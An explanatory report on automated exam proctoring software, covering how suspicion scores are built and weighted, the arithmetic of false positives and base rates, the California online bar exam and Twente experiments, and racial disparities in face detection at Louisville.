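# Automated exam proctoring: false accusations, unequal errors and the limits of oversight

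## How proctoring software turns a recorded exam into a suspicion score

Remote proctoring means supervising an exam through the candidate's own camera, microphone and computer instead of in an exam hall. In automated proctoring, software does part of this work. It records the session, flags moments that look unusual and often combines the flags into a suspicion score. Universities use it for course exams, and licensing boards and employers use it to test applicants. Since 2020, students, researchers and legislators have complained that the software wrongly flags honest candidates, and does so more often for some groups than for others.

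### Kinds of proctoring and the companies that sell it

*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) divides proctoring into three types. In live proctoring, a person watches the candidate in real time. In recorded proctoring, a person reviews the video and computer logs afterwards. In automated proctoring, software flags suspicious events and a person reviews them. Many institutions also use a lockdown browser, which stops the candidate from opening other programs or copying text but does not, on its own, assess behaviour.

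Real products mix these types. With Honorlock's *Live Pop-In*, for example, software monitors the exam and a trained proctor joins the session if something looks wrong. Honorlock, which sells this as an alternative to fully automated systems, claims in its marketing that those systems generate "endless false flags". BCcampus' *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens* (2025), a set of slides from British Columbia, adds a category in which software can remove a candidate from an exam with no human oversight. The slides also describe Proctorio, a large vendor, as automating decisions. Proctorio disagrees in *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide*, saying that candidates who leave the frame stay in the exam unless the administrator has specifically set it up otherwise. The dispute is partly about who makes the decision when a person chooses a rule and software applies it.

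Five vendors dominated exam proctoring in North American higher education when the pandemic began. *Proctoring Software in Higher Ed*, by Royce Kimmons and George Veletsianos (EDUCAUSE Review, 2021), reports the vendors' shares from an April 2020 poll by Educause, an association for technology in higher education: Respondus 65 percent, ProctorU 23, Proctorio 17, and Examity and Honorlock 12 each. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an institution can use several products. Respondus makes a lockdown browser and Respondus Monitor, the webcam system that works with it. Proctorio mainly sells automated proctoring, and its software runs as a Chrome extension. Another vendor, ExamSoft, sells a recording and review product called ExamMonitor.

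The pandemic turned remote proctoring from a niche service into a common one within weeks. Inside Higher Ed (2020) reported that in the same Educause poll, 54 percent of institutions were using it and another 23 percent were considering or planning it. Vendors that relied on human proctors struggled to keep up. According to Higher Ed Dive, ProctorU hired some 250 proctors in the first weeks, and Examity hired around 150 proctors and technical staff and planned to add at least 500 more people in April. Asim Ali of Auburn University told the outlet that his institution preferred software partly because it avoided the uneven quality of newly hired proctors.

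These adoption figures cover more than automated scoring. The most popular method in the Educause poll was restricting the candidate's computer. Kimmons and Veletsianos searched 2,155 college and university websites in November 2020 and found that nearly 63 percent mentioned one of the five vendors, but a mention of Respondus might refer only to its lockdown browser. The University of Victoria in Canada, for example, supported that browser but refused to approve Respondus Monitor. The software has kept spreading since then. In October 2026, the test-preparation company UWorld (2026) added Respondus Monitor to the platform it sells to nursing schools.

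### From the webcam to the institution's decision

In January 2021, after six US senators had asked about its accuracy and handling of privacy, Proctorio published a letter describing its product in unusual detail (Proctorio, 2021). According to the letter, an administrator at the institution (usually the course instructor) decides for each exam whether to record video, sound, the screen, web traffic and the room, and can choose different settings for different candidates.

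The software then tests the camera, the lighting and the microphone. It may ask the candidate to hold an identity card up to the webcam and to turn the camera around the room. In the basic identity check, the software stores the picture of the card for the administrator to compare later. For an extra fee, a Proctorio employee made the comparison before the exam started. *Reporting & data*, from another vendor, Examity, describes a different identity check, which gives a yellow or red mark to a candidate whose typing rhythm differs from the one recorded at registration.

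Before letting the candidate in, the software also looks for a face. This step is easy to confuse with identification, and Proctorio distinguishes three techniques by the question each one answers:

- Face detection: is there a face in this picture?
- Face recognition: does this face match the face in another picture?
- Gaze detection: if there is a face, where is it looking?

Error rates for face detection and face recognition are not interchangeable, because the two techniques fail in different ways. When detection fails, a candidate who is sitting at the desk appears to be absent, whereas a recognition failure makes the right candidate appear to be someone else. Engineers measure this kind of recognition failure with the false non-match rate, which is how often a system fails to match two images of the same person.

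Vendors also differ in their techniques. In 2021 Proctorio wrote that it used face and gaze detection but never face recognition. Respondus Monitor has a flag for a "different person" in the frame, which implies some comparison between faces. YouTestMe, a testing platform, goes further and lists "Face does not match the profile" among the measurements behind its score.

Once the exam starts, the software analyses the video frame by frame. Proctorio told the senators that it marks three kinds of event: head movement suggesting that the candidate is reading something away from the screen, no visible face (the candidate may have left), and two faces at once (somebody may have come in). Each description includes a guess about what the event means. The company acknowledged that gaze detection can show which direction a person is looking but not what they are looking at. Checking a clock would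 produce much the same measurement as reading notes taped beside it.

The software analyzes sound in a similar way. It samples the background noise before the exam so it can distinguish a quiet room from talking, then marks passages that may contain speech. According to the University of Florida's *Honorlock AI Flags and Proctor Alerts*, Honorlock marks any "audio spike" above a threshold, listens for phrases such as "Hey Siri" that wake a voice assistant, and stores a transcript when someone speaks.

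The rest of the data comes from activity on the computer. Honorlock records attempts to leave the exam window, right-click, copy text or capture the screen. Proctorio can also measure keystrokes, mouse movement, scrolling and changes to the size of the browser window. An attempt to open a second program is a fairly definite event, whereas "looking away" in the video depends on the threshold the vendor or the instructor sets.

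The software flags each event that meets its criteria, marking that moment in the recording for possible review. It then combines flags and measurements into a suspicion score and ranks the recordings by it. Texas State University tells its staff that instructors using Proctorio see a class list running from the highest score, in red, to the lowest, in green. Clicking a name opens the video with a timeline of incidents.

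Institutions handle the results differently. The University of Michigan's *Respondus Monitor Review Procedure* tells reviewers to look at new results within 48 hours, check every candidate with a high score, and either enter "Violation" or refer the case to a faculty member. The University of Iowa's *What is a Flag?* warns pharmacy students that ExamMonitor will flag a trip to the bathroom, but assures them that a proctor or manager looks at the recording before anyone faces a penalty. Both describe human review, in which a person examines a flagged recording before the institution accuses or penalises the candidate. Vendors stress the importance of this step. Proctorio wrote to the senators that its software makes no determinations about cheating, and therefore makes no inaccurate ones.

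### Two scoring designs

In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands ran a mock exam with 30 volunteers and described how they found the scoring to work. Proctorio first computes eight "frame metrics" for each image in the recording: navigating away from the exam, keystrokes, copying and pasting, resizing the browser, audio levels, head and eye movement, multiple faces, and leaving the room. Each metric has a weight, which sets how serious that behaviour is relative to the others, according to Temple University's *Proctorio Best Practices and Recommended Settings* (2021).

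The second input to the score is a set of "abnormalities", which the instructor can only switch on or off. These compare each candidate with everyone else who took the exam, for example on how long they took, when they started or how much they scrolled. *How to understand the proctoring report*, a guide from the practice-test seller MeasureUp, describes them as highlighting statistically significant differences.

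From these inputs, the software produces a suspicion level between 0 and 100 and a count of abnormalities. By default, a level up to 35 is low, 36 to 59 is medium, and 60 or more is high. Bergmans and colleagues' description could mean that the count feeds into the level, but their results list the two separately, so it is unclear how much an abnormality raises the level, if at all.

The weights have a large effect on the score. Proctorio's default profile at Twente gave seven of the metrics a weight of 1 and keystrokes a weight of 0. The researchers also made an "audio" profile, which raised the weight of audio levels to 3 and switched on the matching abnormality. Of the 40 recorded attempts, which included restarts, 14 scored above 35 under the default profile and 37 did under the audio profile. One honest student's score rose from 21 to 41 on the same recording. The researchers had designed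 the audio profile to catch students they already knew were cheating, so an ordinary instructor might never choose it. But an instructor could, even after seeing the results. Taft College's *Reviewing Exams with Proctorio* (2020) notes that moving from the "lenient" to the "moderate" setting raises suspicion levels even after the class has finished.

An invented example shows how this works for individuals. Suppose the software multiplies the points for each behaviour by that behaviour's weight, then adds up the results. Proctorio has not published its actual formula. Two honest candidates take the exam. Candidate A keeps looking down to do calculations on scratch paper, and Candidate B lives in a noisy household.

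| Invented example | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Head and eye movement, points at weight 1 | 14 | 4 |
| Audio levels, points at weight 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Leaving the room, points at weight 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Score with every weight at 1 | 23 (low) | 23 (low) |
| Score with head and eye movement at 2 | 37 (medium) | 27 (low) |
| Score with head and eye movement at 4 | 65 (high) | 35 (low) |

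With equal weights, the two candidates tie. Doubling one weight adds 14 points to Candidate A's score and moves it into the medium band, while Candidate B's stays in the low band. An instructor who worried more about whispered answers than hidden notes would have raised the audio weight instead, and Candidate B would have looked more suspicious. The score therefore depends on both the candidate's behaviour and the instructor's assumptions about how people cheat, and it does not show how much each contributed.

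Some institutions review by rank instead of using the boundaries. Bergmans and colleagues cite a recommendation from the technical university in Eindhoven that staff should always check the top 20 percent of suspicion levels. This rule ensures that staff review some recordings whatever the settings. It also means that in an exam with 100 candidates, staff review 20 people even if all 100 are honest.

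Respondus Monitor rates each exam's "Review Priority" as low, medium or high, with a coloured bar. Respondus says it bases this grade on the webcam video, the computer and network, and the candidate's interaction with the exam, such as when answers were saved or whether the candidate left early. Instructors choose one of three sensitivity levels, Strict, Standard or Relaxed, but cannot weight behaviours individually. Strict adds a flag for a face that is partly out of view. Relaxed depends less on finding a face and more on whether somebody is in the picture, and Respondus recommends it when candidates may use notes or write on paper. As with Proctorio, instructors can choose the level after the exam. Grand Valley State University's *Sensitivity Levels for Respondus Monitor Proctoring Results* (2024) tells instructors that changing the setting immediately updates the scores and rankings.

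A high priority may also have little to do with behaviour. According to McMaster University's *How do I interpret the Respondus LockDown Browser priority report?*, the grade reflects both possible violations and the quality of the data. Respondus's list of flags includes internet interruptions, a disconnected webcam, repeated lighting alerts and a low rate of face detection. There is a reasonable case for including these, since a recording that doesn't show the candidate provides no reassurance, but the resulting scale doesn't distinguish possible cheating from a poor recording. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), a University of Louisville study that found higher priorities for darker-skinned students, described the grade used in autumn 2020 as an indication of the relative likelihood of cheating. Respondus now describes it as a guide to which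 sessions deserve a closer look.

### What has changed, and what vendors still withhold

Proctoring products have changed since most of the research on them was done. YouTestMe's *How to Disable AI-Based Features in Proctorio Live Session* separates Proctorio's detections into those that use machine learning (several faces, looking away, leaving the room, speech, mobile phones) and those that follow fixed rules (audio levels, a covered camera). Speech detection can now distinguish a voice from typing, traffic or a barking dog, which should remove some of the cruder errors of a simple volume threshold. Alerts for phones and voice assistants are still being introduced and do not affect the suspicion level. Institutions can exclude machine learning from the score by setting the relevant weights to 0.

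The default settings may have changed too. Proctorio now states in *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide* that it sets the suspicion level to zero by default, so nobody is flagged until an administrator changes the setting. In the default profile at Twente, however, most weights were set to 1. The two accounts may describe different versions of the product, or the company may mean something else by "default". On its current product page, Proctorio also offers a live identity check that uses document validation and "image matching", but it does not specify whether a person or a program does the matching. The company's 2021 assurances about face recognition may not apply to this newer feature.

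Neither company publishes enough in these documents for an outsider to recalculate a score. In its letter to the senators, Proctorio called its ranking "transparent and controlled by the customer". That is partly right, because an instructor can see and change the weights. But the instructor cannot see how far, or for how long, a head must turn before the movement counts, or how the software converts a count of suspicious images into a number out of 100. Respondus discloses less. According to its guide, the Review Priority is based on flagged events, "including weights and other adjustments to the data", but the guide does not include the weights or the adjustments.

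Respondus once told instructors that there were more "false positives" than "true positives" and that flags relying on face detection were often incorrect. This warning appeared in an older version of its guide, preserved in UCA's *Respondus Monitor*, a university help page. The current guide omits the warning and describes reducing false positives as a goal. The software may have improved enough to make the warning obsolete, but the guide gives no error rate that would show whether it has.

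The company also uses "false positive" in a narrow sense, to mean that the software marked a candidate as missing while their face was plainly visible. Under this definition, flagging a candidate who leaned out of view to pick up a pencil is a correct detection. For someone facing an accusation, the more important sense is broader and covers any flag or high score given to a candidate who did not cheat. A vendor could eliminate every false positive in the narrow sense and still flag many candidates who did not cheat.

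### The inference from unusual behaviour to cheating

Every suspicion score depends on three assumptions: cheating changes how people behave, the camera, microphone and computer capture the change, and honest people rarely behave in the same way. If these hold, unusual behaviour is evidence of cheating. Vendors seldom state this reasoning, and they can fairly reply that they leave the conclusion to the institution. Respondus, for example, tells instructors that "Flags aren't cheating." But a ranking is useful only if recordings near the top are more likely to contain cheating than recordings near the bottom, so the software depends on this reasoning even when a person makes the final decision.

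Whether cheating changes behaviour depends on the method. An executive at Examity gave Inside Higher Ed the example of a candidate who keeps turning over a hand to look at the palm, and that kind of cheating is visible. But the premise that cheating shows in behaviour holds generally only if the common methods all produce movements, sounds or computer activity that an honest attempt does not. Cheaters also adapt. When researchers asked six Twente students to cheat, one paused while scrolling to avoid looking abnormal, and Proctorio flagged none of the six.

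Even if the behaviour does change, the equipment has to pick it up. A laptop camera points at the face, so the staff who reviewed the Twente recordings could not see anything below the chest, where a candidate might hold a phone. The room scans were often too blurred to help. One student disabled the microphone after the opening check and took answers over a voice call. Virtual machines, which run a second computer inside the first, went undetected. Detection depends on a camera angle, lighting and access to the computer that a candidate's own bedroom and laptop may not provide for the whole exam.

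The premise that most affects innocent candidates is that honest people rarely look away, talk, move or leave the frame during an exam. The University of Pittsburgh's *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)* advises against using Proctorio for open-book exams because candidates who look up and down at their notes are likely to trigger "false flags". At Twente, staff found honest students who had many flags because they were restless or working on paper, and many others had flags for an irregular screen resolution. So the premise can be roughly true for one exam but not another, or for most candidates but not for a particular person or group.

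Proctorio identifies abnormalities by comparing each candidate with the rest of the class, whose behaviour it treats as normal. This works if most candidates are honest and work in similar ways. If half of a class shared answers, sharing could become the norm, and a student who worked alone at an unusual pace might stand out. The comparison also cannot show why a candidate differs from the group.

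Suppose, finally, that all three premises hold to some degree. How strong is the evidence then? Statisticians describe the first two premises together with sensitivity, the share of cheating candidates whom the software flags. (Respondus uses the same word for its Strict, Standard and Relaxed settings, which are something else.) The third premise corresponds to the false positive rate, the share of honest candidates whom the software flags. The base rate is the share of all candidates who cheat. Together they determine the predictive value, which is the share of flagged candidates who did cheat:

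predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

If the software flags honest and cheating candidates at the same rate, the predictive value (the share of flagged candidates who cheated) equals the base rate of cheating, so a flag carries no information. A flag is evidence of cheating only to the extent that sensitivity exceeds the false positive rate. It can still be weak evidence where cheating is rare, because there are many more honest candidates to flag.

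## How often a flag means cheating

Predictive value depends on three rates, and a person reading a proctoring report usually knows none of them. Suppose 1,000 candidates sit an exam and 2 percent of them cheat. If the software has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent, it flags 12 of the 20 cheating candidates and 98 of the 980 honest ones.

| Invented exam | Cheated | Honest | Total |
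|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 882 | 890 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 110 flagged candidates, 12 cheated, so the predictive value is about 11 percent. The other 98 were honest, so the chance that a flag is wrong is about 89 percent. This can be confused with the false positive rate, which is 10 percent because it divides the same 98 by all 980 honest candidates.

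The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before a flag, the odds that a candidate cheated are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here it is 60 ÷ 10 = 6, so the odds rise to 6 to 49, which is the same 11 percent. For a flag to be right more often than wrong, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 49. With a sensitivity of 60 percent, that means a false positive rate below about 1.2 percent.

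Some detectors may be that precise. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, describe software that Duolingo, their employer, uses in its online English test to spot candidates who are typing out text from another source. At the threshold they chose, they estimate that it flags about 1 percent of candidates who are not doing so. If such a detector caught 60 percent of the cheats in the invented exam, it would flag 12 cheats and about 10 honest people, rather than 98. Nearly half of the flags would still be wrong. The 1 percent is also for a single typing signal, and a product that combines several detectors gives an honest candidate more ways to set one off.

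The base rate matters just as much, and people disagree widely about it. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a systematic review of surveys by Newton and Essex, in which the share of students who said they had cheated in an online exam rose from 29.9 percent before the pandemic to 54.7 percent during it. With those base rates, the software in the invented exam would have a predictive value of 72 and 88 percent, respectively. The break-even point, where half of the flags are right, is a base rate of about 14 percent. So two people who do the arithmetic correctly can reach opposite conclusions about the same software's flags if one thinks cheating is rampant and the other thinks it is rare.

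The survey figures are a poor substitute for a base rate, though. The base rate in the formula refers to one particular exam, and a student who admits to having cheated online may not have cheated in that one. The reviewers also warn that students probably underreport cheating. Proctoring may itself deter cheating, which would lower the base rate and make each flag less likely to indicate cheating. *What exam scores can and cannot prove* describes a comparison of 648 students in two online courses, in which average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower under webcam proctoring than in earlier, unproctored classes. Less cheating could explain the drop, but so could stress or other changes between terms.

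These percentages also describe only one exam. If errors are independent, an honest student who sits ten exams, each with a 10 percent false positive rate, has a 65 percent chance of being flagged at least once. The errors probably aren't independent, because someone who habitually looks down while thinking will do it in every exam. Some honest students are therefore likely to be flagged repeatedly and others never.

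### The California bar exam of October 2020

California's first online bar exam, the test that law graduates must pass to practise, has unusually complete figures on flags and their outcomes. The State Bar of California ran the exam with software from ExamSoft, which flagged 3,190 of the 9,301 people who took the entire exam (Bloomberg Tax, *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating*, 2020). After staff reviewed the flagged videos, the State Bar notified 432 candidates of suspected violations (Bloomberg Law, *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar*, 2020). By 8 January 2021 it had affirmed 47 sanctionable cases (Bloomberg Tax, *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test*, 2021).

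| Stage | Candidates | Share of all candidates | Share of flagged candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 9,301 | 100% | |
| Flagged by the software | 3,190 | 34.3% | 100% |
| Notified of a suspected violation | 432 | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Violation affirmed | 47 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

If everyone outside the group of 47 was honest, the software flagged 3,143 of 9,254 honest candidates, a false positive rate of about 34 percent. The true rate is probably slightly higher, because the software could only flag people who took the exam online, and ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reported that only 8,920 did. Counting only those people, the rate is 35 percent.

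The assumption that everyone else was honest has little effect on this estimate. If the State Bar had been far too lenient and 10 percent of the flagged candidates had cheated, the false positive rate would still be about 32 percent, because most of the flagged candidates would still be honest.

Any estimate of the software's sensitivity depends on how many unflagged candidates are assumed to have cheated. The State Bar investigated the candidates whom the software had flagged, but nobody counted the cheats among the 5,730 online candidates whom it had not. Assuming the 47 affirmed cases were all cheats, the sensitivity was 100 percent if no unflagged candidate cheated, 50 percent if 47 did, and about 14 percent if 5 percent of them did. All three estimates fit the published counts equally well.

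Fauss, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Selection Policies for Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detectors* that when people check only what the software selects, institutions cannot measure the false negative rate, the share of cheating candidates whom the software misses. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged recordings would help, but it would reveal only cheating that the camera, microphone or computer log had captured.

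The 1.5 percent is also hard to interpret. Fewer than 47 candidates were confirmed to have cheated, because the affirmed cases included leaving the camera's view and having an electronic device, food or drink in the room. But the State Bar upheld a case only on "clear and convincing evidence", so it may have cleared some people who did cheat. The figure measures how often a flag led to a proven breach of the rules, which is not quite the predictive value. Even if all 432 notified candidates had cheated, and staff had missed no cheats among the rest, the predictive value would have been only 13.5 percent.

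Many of the flags were not about cheating. Teresa Ruano, a spokeswoman for the State Bar, told Bloomberg Tax that some candidates had brought food, drinks or digital clocks into the room, which a proctor at an exam hall would normally have stopped at the door. A flag for a forbidden cup of coffee identifies a real breach of the rules, and is a false positive only in the sense that the candidate did not cheat. Other flags had technical causes. EFF, a US digital rights group, wrote that many candidates with Lenovo laptops seemed to have been flagged because the software could not access the internal microphone. One candidate, whose laptop crashed during the first essay, received a notice for using an electronic device. He told ABA Journal that he had spent nearly three hours on the phone seeking technical help.

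The State Bar and EFF drew very different conclusions from these numbers. The State Bar's admissions director said that 3,000-plus flags were "not alarming" given how many people had applied, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One*. The number of candidates explains why there were so many flags, but not why the software flagged a third of the candidates. EFF concluded that the vast majority of those flagged had not cheated, and the later counts support that. It also called the software "surveillance snake oil", but the counts cannot settle that broader charge because they do not show how many cheats the software caught or missed.

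### The Twente experiment

To measure sensitivity, researchers need to know who cheated before they look at the results. Bergmans and colleagues did this at Twente by assigning the roles themselves. They recruited 30 volunteers from the university's 720 computer science undergraduates, paid them as teaching assistants and gave them a test modelled on one they had already taken. They told six to cheat however they chose. They asked another five to act nervously, by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual, to see whether this would produce false positives. The other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

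Six staff members then reviewed the recordings, with one reviewer per recording. They didn't know who had which role, but they saw Proctorio's results. They watched the whole video if the suspicion level was above 30, checked the marked moments if it was between 21 and 30, and made only a spot check if it was 20 or below.

Proctorio flagged none of the six cheating students and none of the 24 honest ones. The human reviewers caught one of the six and suspected one of the 24. Bergmans and colleagues concluded that the software's sensitivity was "very close to zero" and compared proctoring to a placebo, which has some effect because people believe it works.

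Six students are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. If Proctorio caught 46 percent of students like these, it would still miss all six in about one of every 40 such experiments (0.54⁶ ≈ 0.025). At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with any sensitivity from zero to about 46 percent, but not with the 60 percent in the invented exam, at least for students like these.

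The Twente study is also weak evidence that honest students are rarely flagged. None of its 24 honest students were flagged, but that result is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 14 percent. If the rate were 10 percent, as in the invented exam with its 98 false positives, there would still be about an 8 percent chance that none of the 24 would be flagged.

There are also reasons to think the software would do better elsewhere than it did in this study. Computer science students know more about evading software than most candidates do. The researchers had asked the six to concentrate on technical methods and told them who the other cheats were so they could exchange ideas. Since the marks did not matter, the six may also have been calmer than someone cheating in a real exam. But the researchers had chosen technical methods partly because they had found traditional ones virtually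 undetectable in a smaller, less formal trial. A less expert group might therefore have been no easier to catch.

Bergmans and colleagues tested only Proctorio, though they argue that it is among the most advanced products of its kind and that others probably share its weaknesses. That is plausible for problems such as the camera's limited view, but the experiment gives no direct evidence about other vendors. Proctorio's spokesperson responded to the experiment by referring Vice to three other studies of online proctoring. As the education writer Stephen Downes noted, Vice found that none of them was a controlled experiment or had tried to find out whether the software catches cheats.

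### Other accuracy tests, including those from 2025 and 2026

In a larger study, *The Accuracy of AI-Based Automatic Proctoring in Online Exams*, Tweissi, Al Etaiwi and Al Eisawi (2022) used proctoring software in 14 courses at a Middle Eastern university and had five human proctors check the results for 244 exam attempts. They counted 74 of the software's decisions, or 30 percent, as incorrect. The software reported more violations on average than the humans did, at about 36 percent on the study's measure compared with about 26 percent.

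This is useful evidence that the software and trained people often disagree, but it can't be used to calculate the software's sensitivity, because the researchers treated the human decision as correct without knowing who had cheated. At Twente, reviewers working from similar recordings missed five out of six cheaters. If the human proctors here also missed most cheaters, they and the software could have agreed on many recordings and both been wrong.

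No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Twente design, with known cheats and known honest candidates, on a commercial proctoring product. In *A Systematic-Narrative Review of Online Proctoring Systems*, Heinrich (2025) compared 33 products using the vendors' websites but could not test them. She found that vendors often left the role of AI in deciding on violations unspecified. *The three-eyed invigilator* presents a research prototype, not in use at institutions, that detected 90 percent of cheating in six scenarios the researchers had scripted. Caveon, which sells an alternative to conventional proctoring, tested human proctors with undercover candidates in *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026), but had no comparison group of honest candidates.

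Researchers still rely on the Twente study because there is nothing newer. *Computer Testing, Formative or Summative, and Proctoring*, a study of a Dutch medical test, cites it for Proctorio's "very low sensitivity" and suggests that proctoring works by deterring people from cheating. A university or a large vendor could manage a better experiment. To measure a sensitivity of around 60 percent to within ten percentage points, researchers would need to tell about 90 people to cheat, fifteen times as many as at Twente.

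### Why one setting flagged nobody and another flagged thousands

The software produced no false positives at Twente and more than 3,000 in California. The products, exams and candidates all differed, but much of the gap probably comes from what counted as a flag. Under Proctorio's default profile, no Twente student reached a suspicion level of 60, the boundary for "high". In California, looking off-screen or having food in the room could be enough to send a recording to the State Bar's staff.

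The next table applies several cut-offs to the published Twente scores under Proctorio's default profile, using the highest score for each student who had to restart. The last column shows what the predictive value would be if 2 percent of candidates cheated.

| Flag everyone scoring at least | Cheating students flagged (of 6) | Honest students flagged (of 24) | Predictive value if 2% cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
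| 60 | 0 | 0 | no flags |
| 48 | 1 | 2 | 4% |
| 36 | 3 | 6 | 4% |
| 25 | 5 | 13 | 3% |
| 13 | 6 | 23 | 2% |

Each lower cut-off in the table catches more cheats but also flags more honest students. At a cut-off of 36, the lower boundary of Proctorio's "medium" band, the software would have caught half of the cheats and wrongly flagged a quarter of the honest students. Catching all six cheats would have meant flagging 23 of the 24 honest students. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the software produces no false positives or that it catches every cheat, but not both at the same cut-off.

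These percentages are rough because the experiment had only six cheats. The two highest scores, 51 and 49, belonged to honest students, so no cut-off could have separated the cheats from everyone else. In the experiment, a third of the students scoring 36 or more were cheats. That share is far higher than 4 percent because the researchers had told a fifth of the group to cheat. Accuracy figures from experiments need to be adjusted for the actual rate of cheating before anyone applies them to a real exam.

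Acting nervously may have raised the scores a little. Two of the five students who did so scored 36 or more, compared with four of the 19 who behaved normally, but these groups are too small to tell a real effect from chance.

Changing the settings can reduce both errors at once only if the recordings contain something that separates cheats from honest candidates. Bergmans and colleagues tested this by looking for settings that would expose each of the six cheats individually, whose identities they already knew. For three of them, no combination put the student in the top 20 percent of scores. An instructor who doesn't know who cheated has much less chance of finding the right settings.

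An institution may set its threshold by how many cases its staff can review. The method of Fauss and colleagues tries to find as many candidates who deserve scrutiny as possible without exceeding a fixed number of reviews per exam. They prefer such a limit to putting a number on how bad each kind of error is, because people without much technical knowledge can discuss how many reviews are feasible. The limit keeps the workload predictable, but if staff always fill the quota, it has the same weakness as Eindhoven's top-20-percent rule.

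Institutions apply another threshold when they decide which flags to pursue. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* compared several states that held remote bar exams in October 2020. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote candidates, or 0.25 percent, and Texas, with 1,116 candidates, sent fewer than 20 notices. California sent 432 notices, to 4.8 percent of its online candidates, about 19 times New York's rate of investigation.

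Californians were probably not 19 times as likely to cheat. Each state set its own rules, and Greg Sarab, who runs another exam software company, Extegrity, suggested to ABA Journal that some states may have ignored harmless behaviour, such as a glance off-screen, that others pursued. New York's low figure therefore doesn't show that its system was more accurate, and could equally mean that more cheats went uncaught.

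### The objection that a flag is only a prompt for review

Vendors can accept this arithmetic and still object to how critics use it. They argue that a flag only tells staff where to look. ExamSoft told ABA Journal that it never sets the rules on what counts as a violation and that only its clients make the final decision. On this view, a false positive takes someone a few minutes to view, and predictive value measures efficiency.

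Flags do help staff choose which recordings to review. In the invented exam, staff would have to watch about 50 randomly chosen recordings for every cheating candidate they found, but only about nine flagged ones. The State Bar of California (2020) used similar reasoning shortly before its exam, when it cited "several independent layers of human review" in its reply to civil liberties lawyers. Its staff later discarded most of the flags.

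But the objection holds only if staff review the flags before acting on them, and often they don't review the recordings at all. Scott McFarland, the chief executive of ProctorU, wrote that institutions were reviewing only 11 percent of the sessions his company had recorded. McFarland (2021), in *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn’t work*, estimated that an instructor would need more than nine hours to check one exam properly for a class of 150. He was announcing that ProctorU's own proctors would review or supervise every session from then on, so he had a commercial reason to stress the problem, but he was also admitting that a service his company had sold did not work as intended.

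The reviewers also have to be very good at recognising honest candidates. In the invented exam, they check flags on 98 honest people and 12 cheats. If they uphold all 12 true flags and 10 percent of the false ones, the institution will accuse 12 cheats and about 10 honest people. For nine in ten of the accused to be cheats, the reviewers could uphold only one of the 98 false flags. Belzak and colleagues found that Duolingo's reviewers upheld between 29 and 50 percent of alerts that the researchers had secretly faked. Even at the lower rate, the institution would accuse about 28 honest people alongside the 12 cheats.

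To judge more accurately whether a flagged candidate cheated, reviewers need evidence independent of the flag. If the software flags a candidate for looking away, video of the candidate looking away confirms the behaviour but adds nothing about its cause. A visible page of notes would be stronger evidence of cheating, because honest candidates rarely have one in a closed-book exam.

A flag can also harm a candidate whom the institution later clears, although the vendors' argument assumes it does not. It may do no harm if staff dismiss it before the candidate hears of it, as they presumably did for most of the 3,190 in California. Harm is more likely for the 379 people there whose notices the State Bar had dropped by January, some of whom had hired lawyers in the meantime. Reviewing flagged recordings also does nothing to catch cheats who were not flagged. In the invented exam, eight of the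 20 cheating candidates are among the 890 people whose recordings nobody opens.

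## Unequal errors by skin tone

The error rates for the California bar exam and the Twente experiment are averages across all participants, which can hide large differences between groups. Since 2020, candidates with dark skin have complained that the software often fails to detect their faces. Discussions of these complaints often conflate four events: a detection failure (the software finds no face), a matching failure (it does not accept the face as the candidate's), a flag, and an accusation of misconduct by the institution.

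Evidence that software misses more dark faces does not by itself show that institutions wrongly accuse more dark-skinned candidates. A detector can miss a face for a second or two without producing a flag, and a reviewer can dismiss a flag before anyone makes an accusation. A matching failure at sign-in can shut a candidate out of the exam, leaving no recording to flag. A difference between groups may therefore grow, shrink or disappear from one stage to the next.

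### Flags and missed faces at Louisville

The most direct evidence on flags comes from *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, in which Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues examined the reports that Respondus Monitor gave instructors at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. The reports covered about 357 students in total, from one exam in each of four large science and technology courses. The researchers measured detection failures and flags, but had no data on whether anyone was accused as a result.

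To classify skin tone, a researcher compared each student's photograph with a six-category scale, and a second researcher did the same for 40 of the photographs. The two chose the same category only 47 percent of the time, but they were within one category of each other 97.5 percent of the time. The team therefore merged the six categories into three.

| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
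|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags per exam | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time under a flag | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Darker-skinned students received about five times as many flags as lighter-skinned ones. "Missing from frame" flags account for roughly four-fifths of that gap, which suggests that face detection was the main source. On average, the software found no face for 22 percent of a darker-skinned student's exam and 8 percent of a lighter-skinned student's. Most students (82 percent) had a low review priority, but darker-skinned students were significantly more likely than other students to have a medium or high one.

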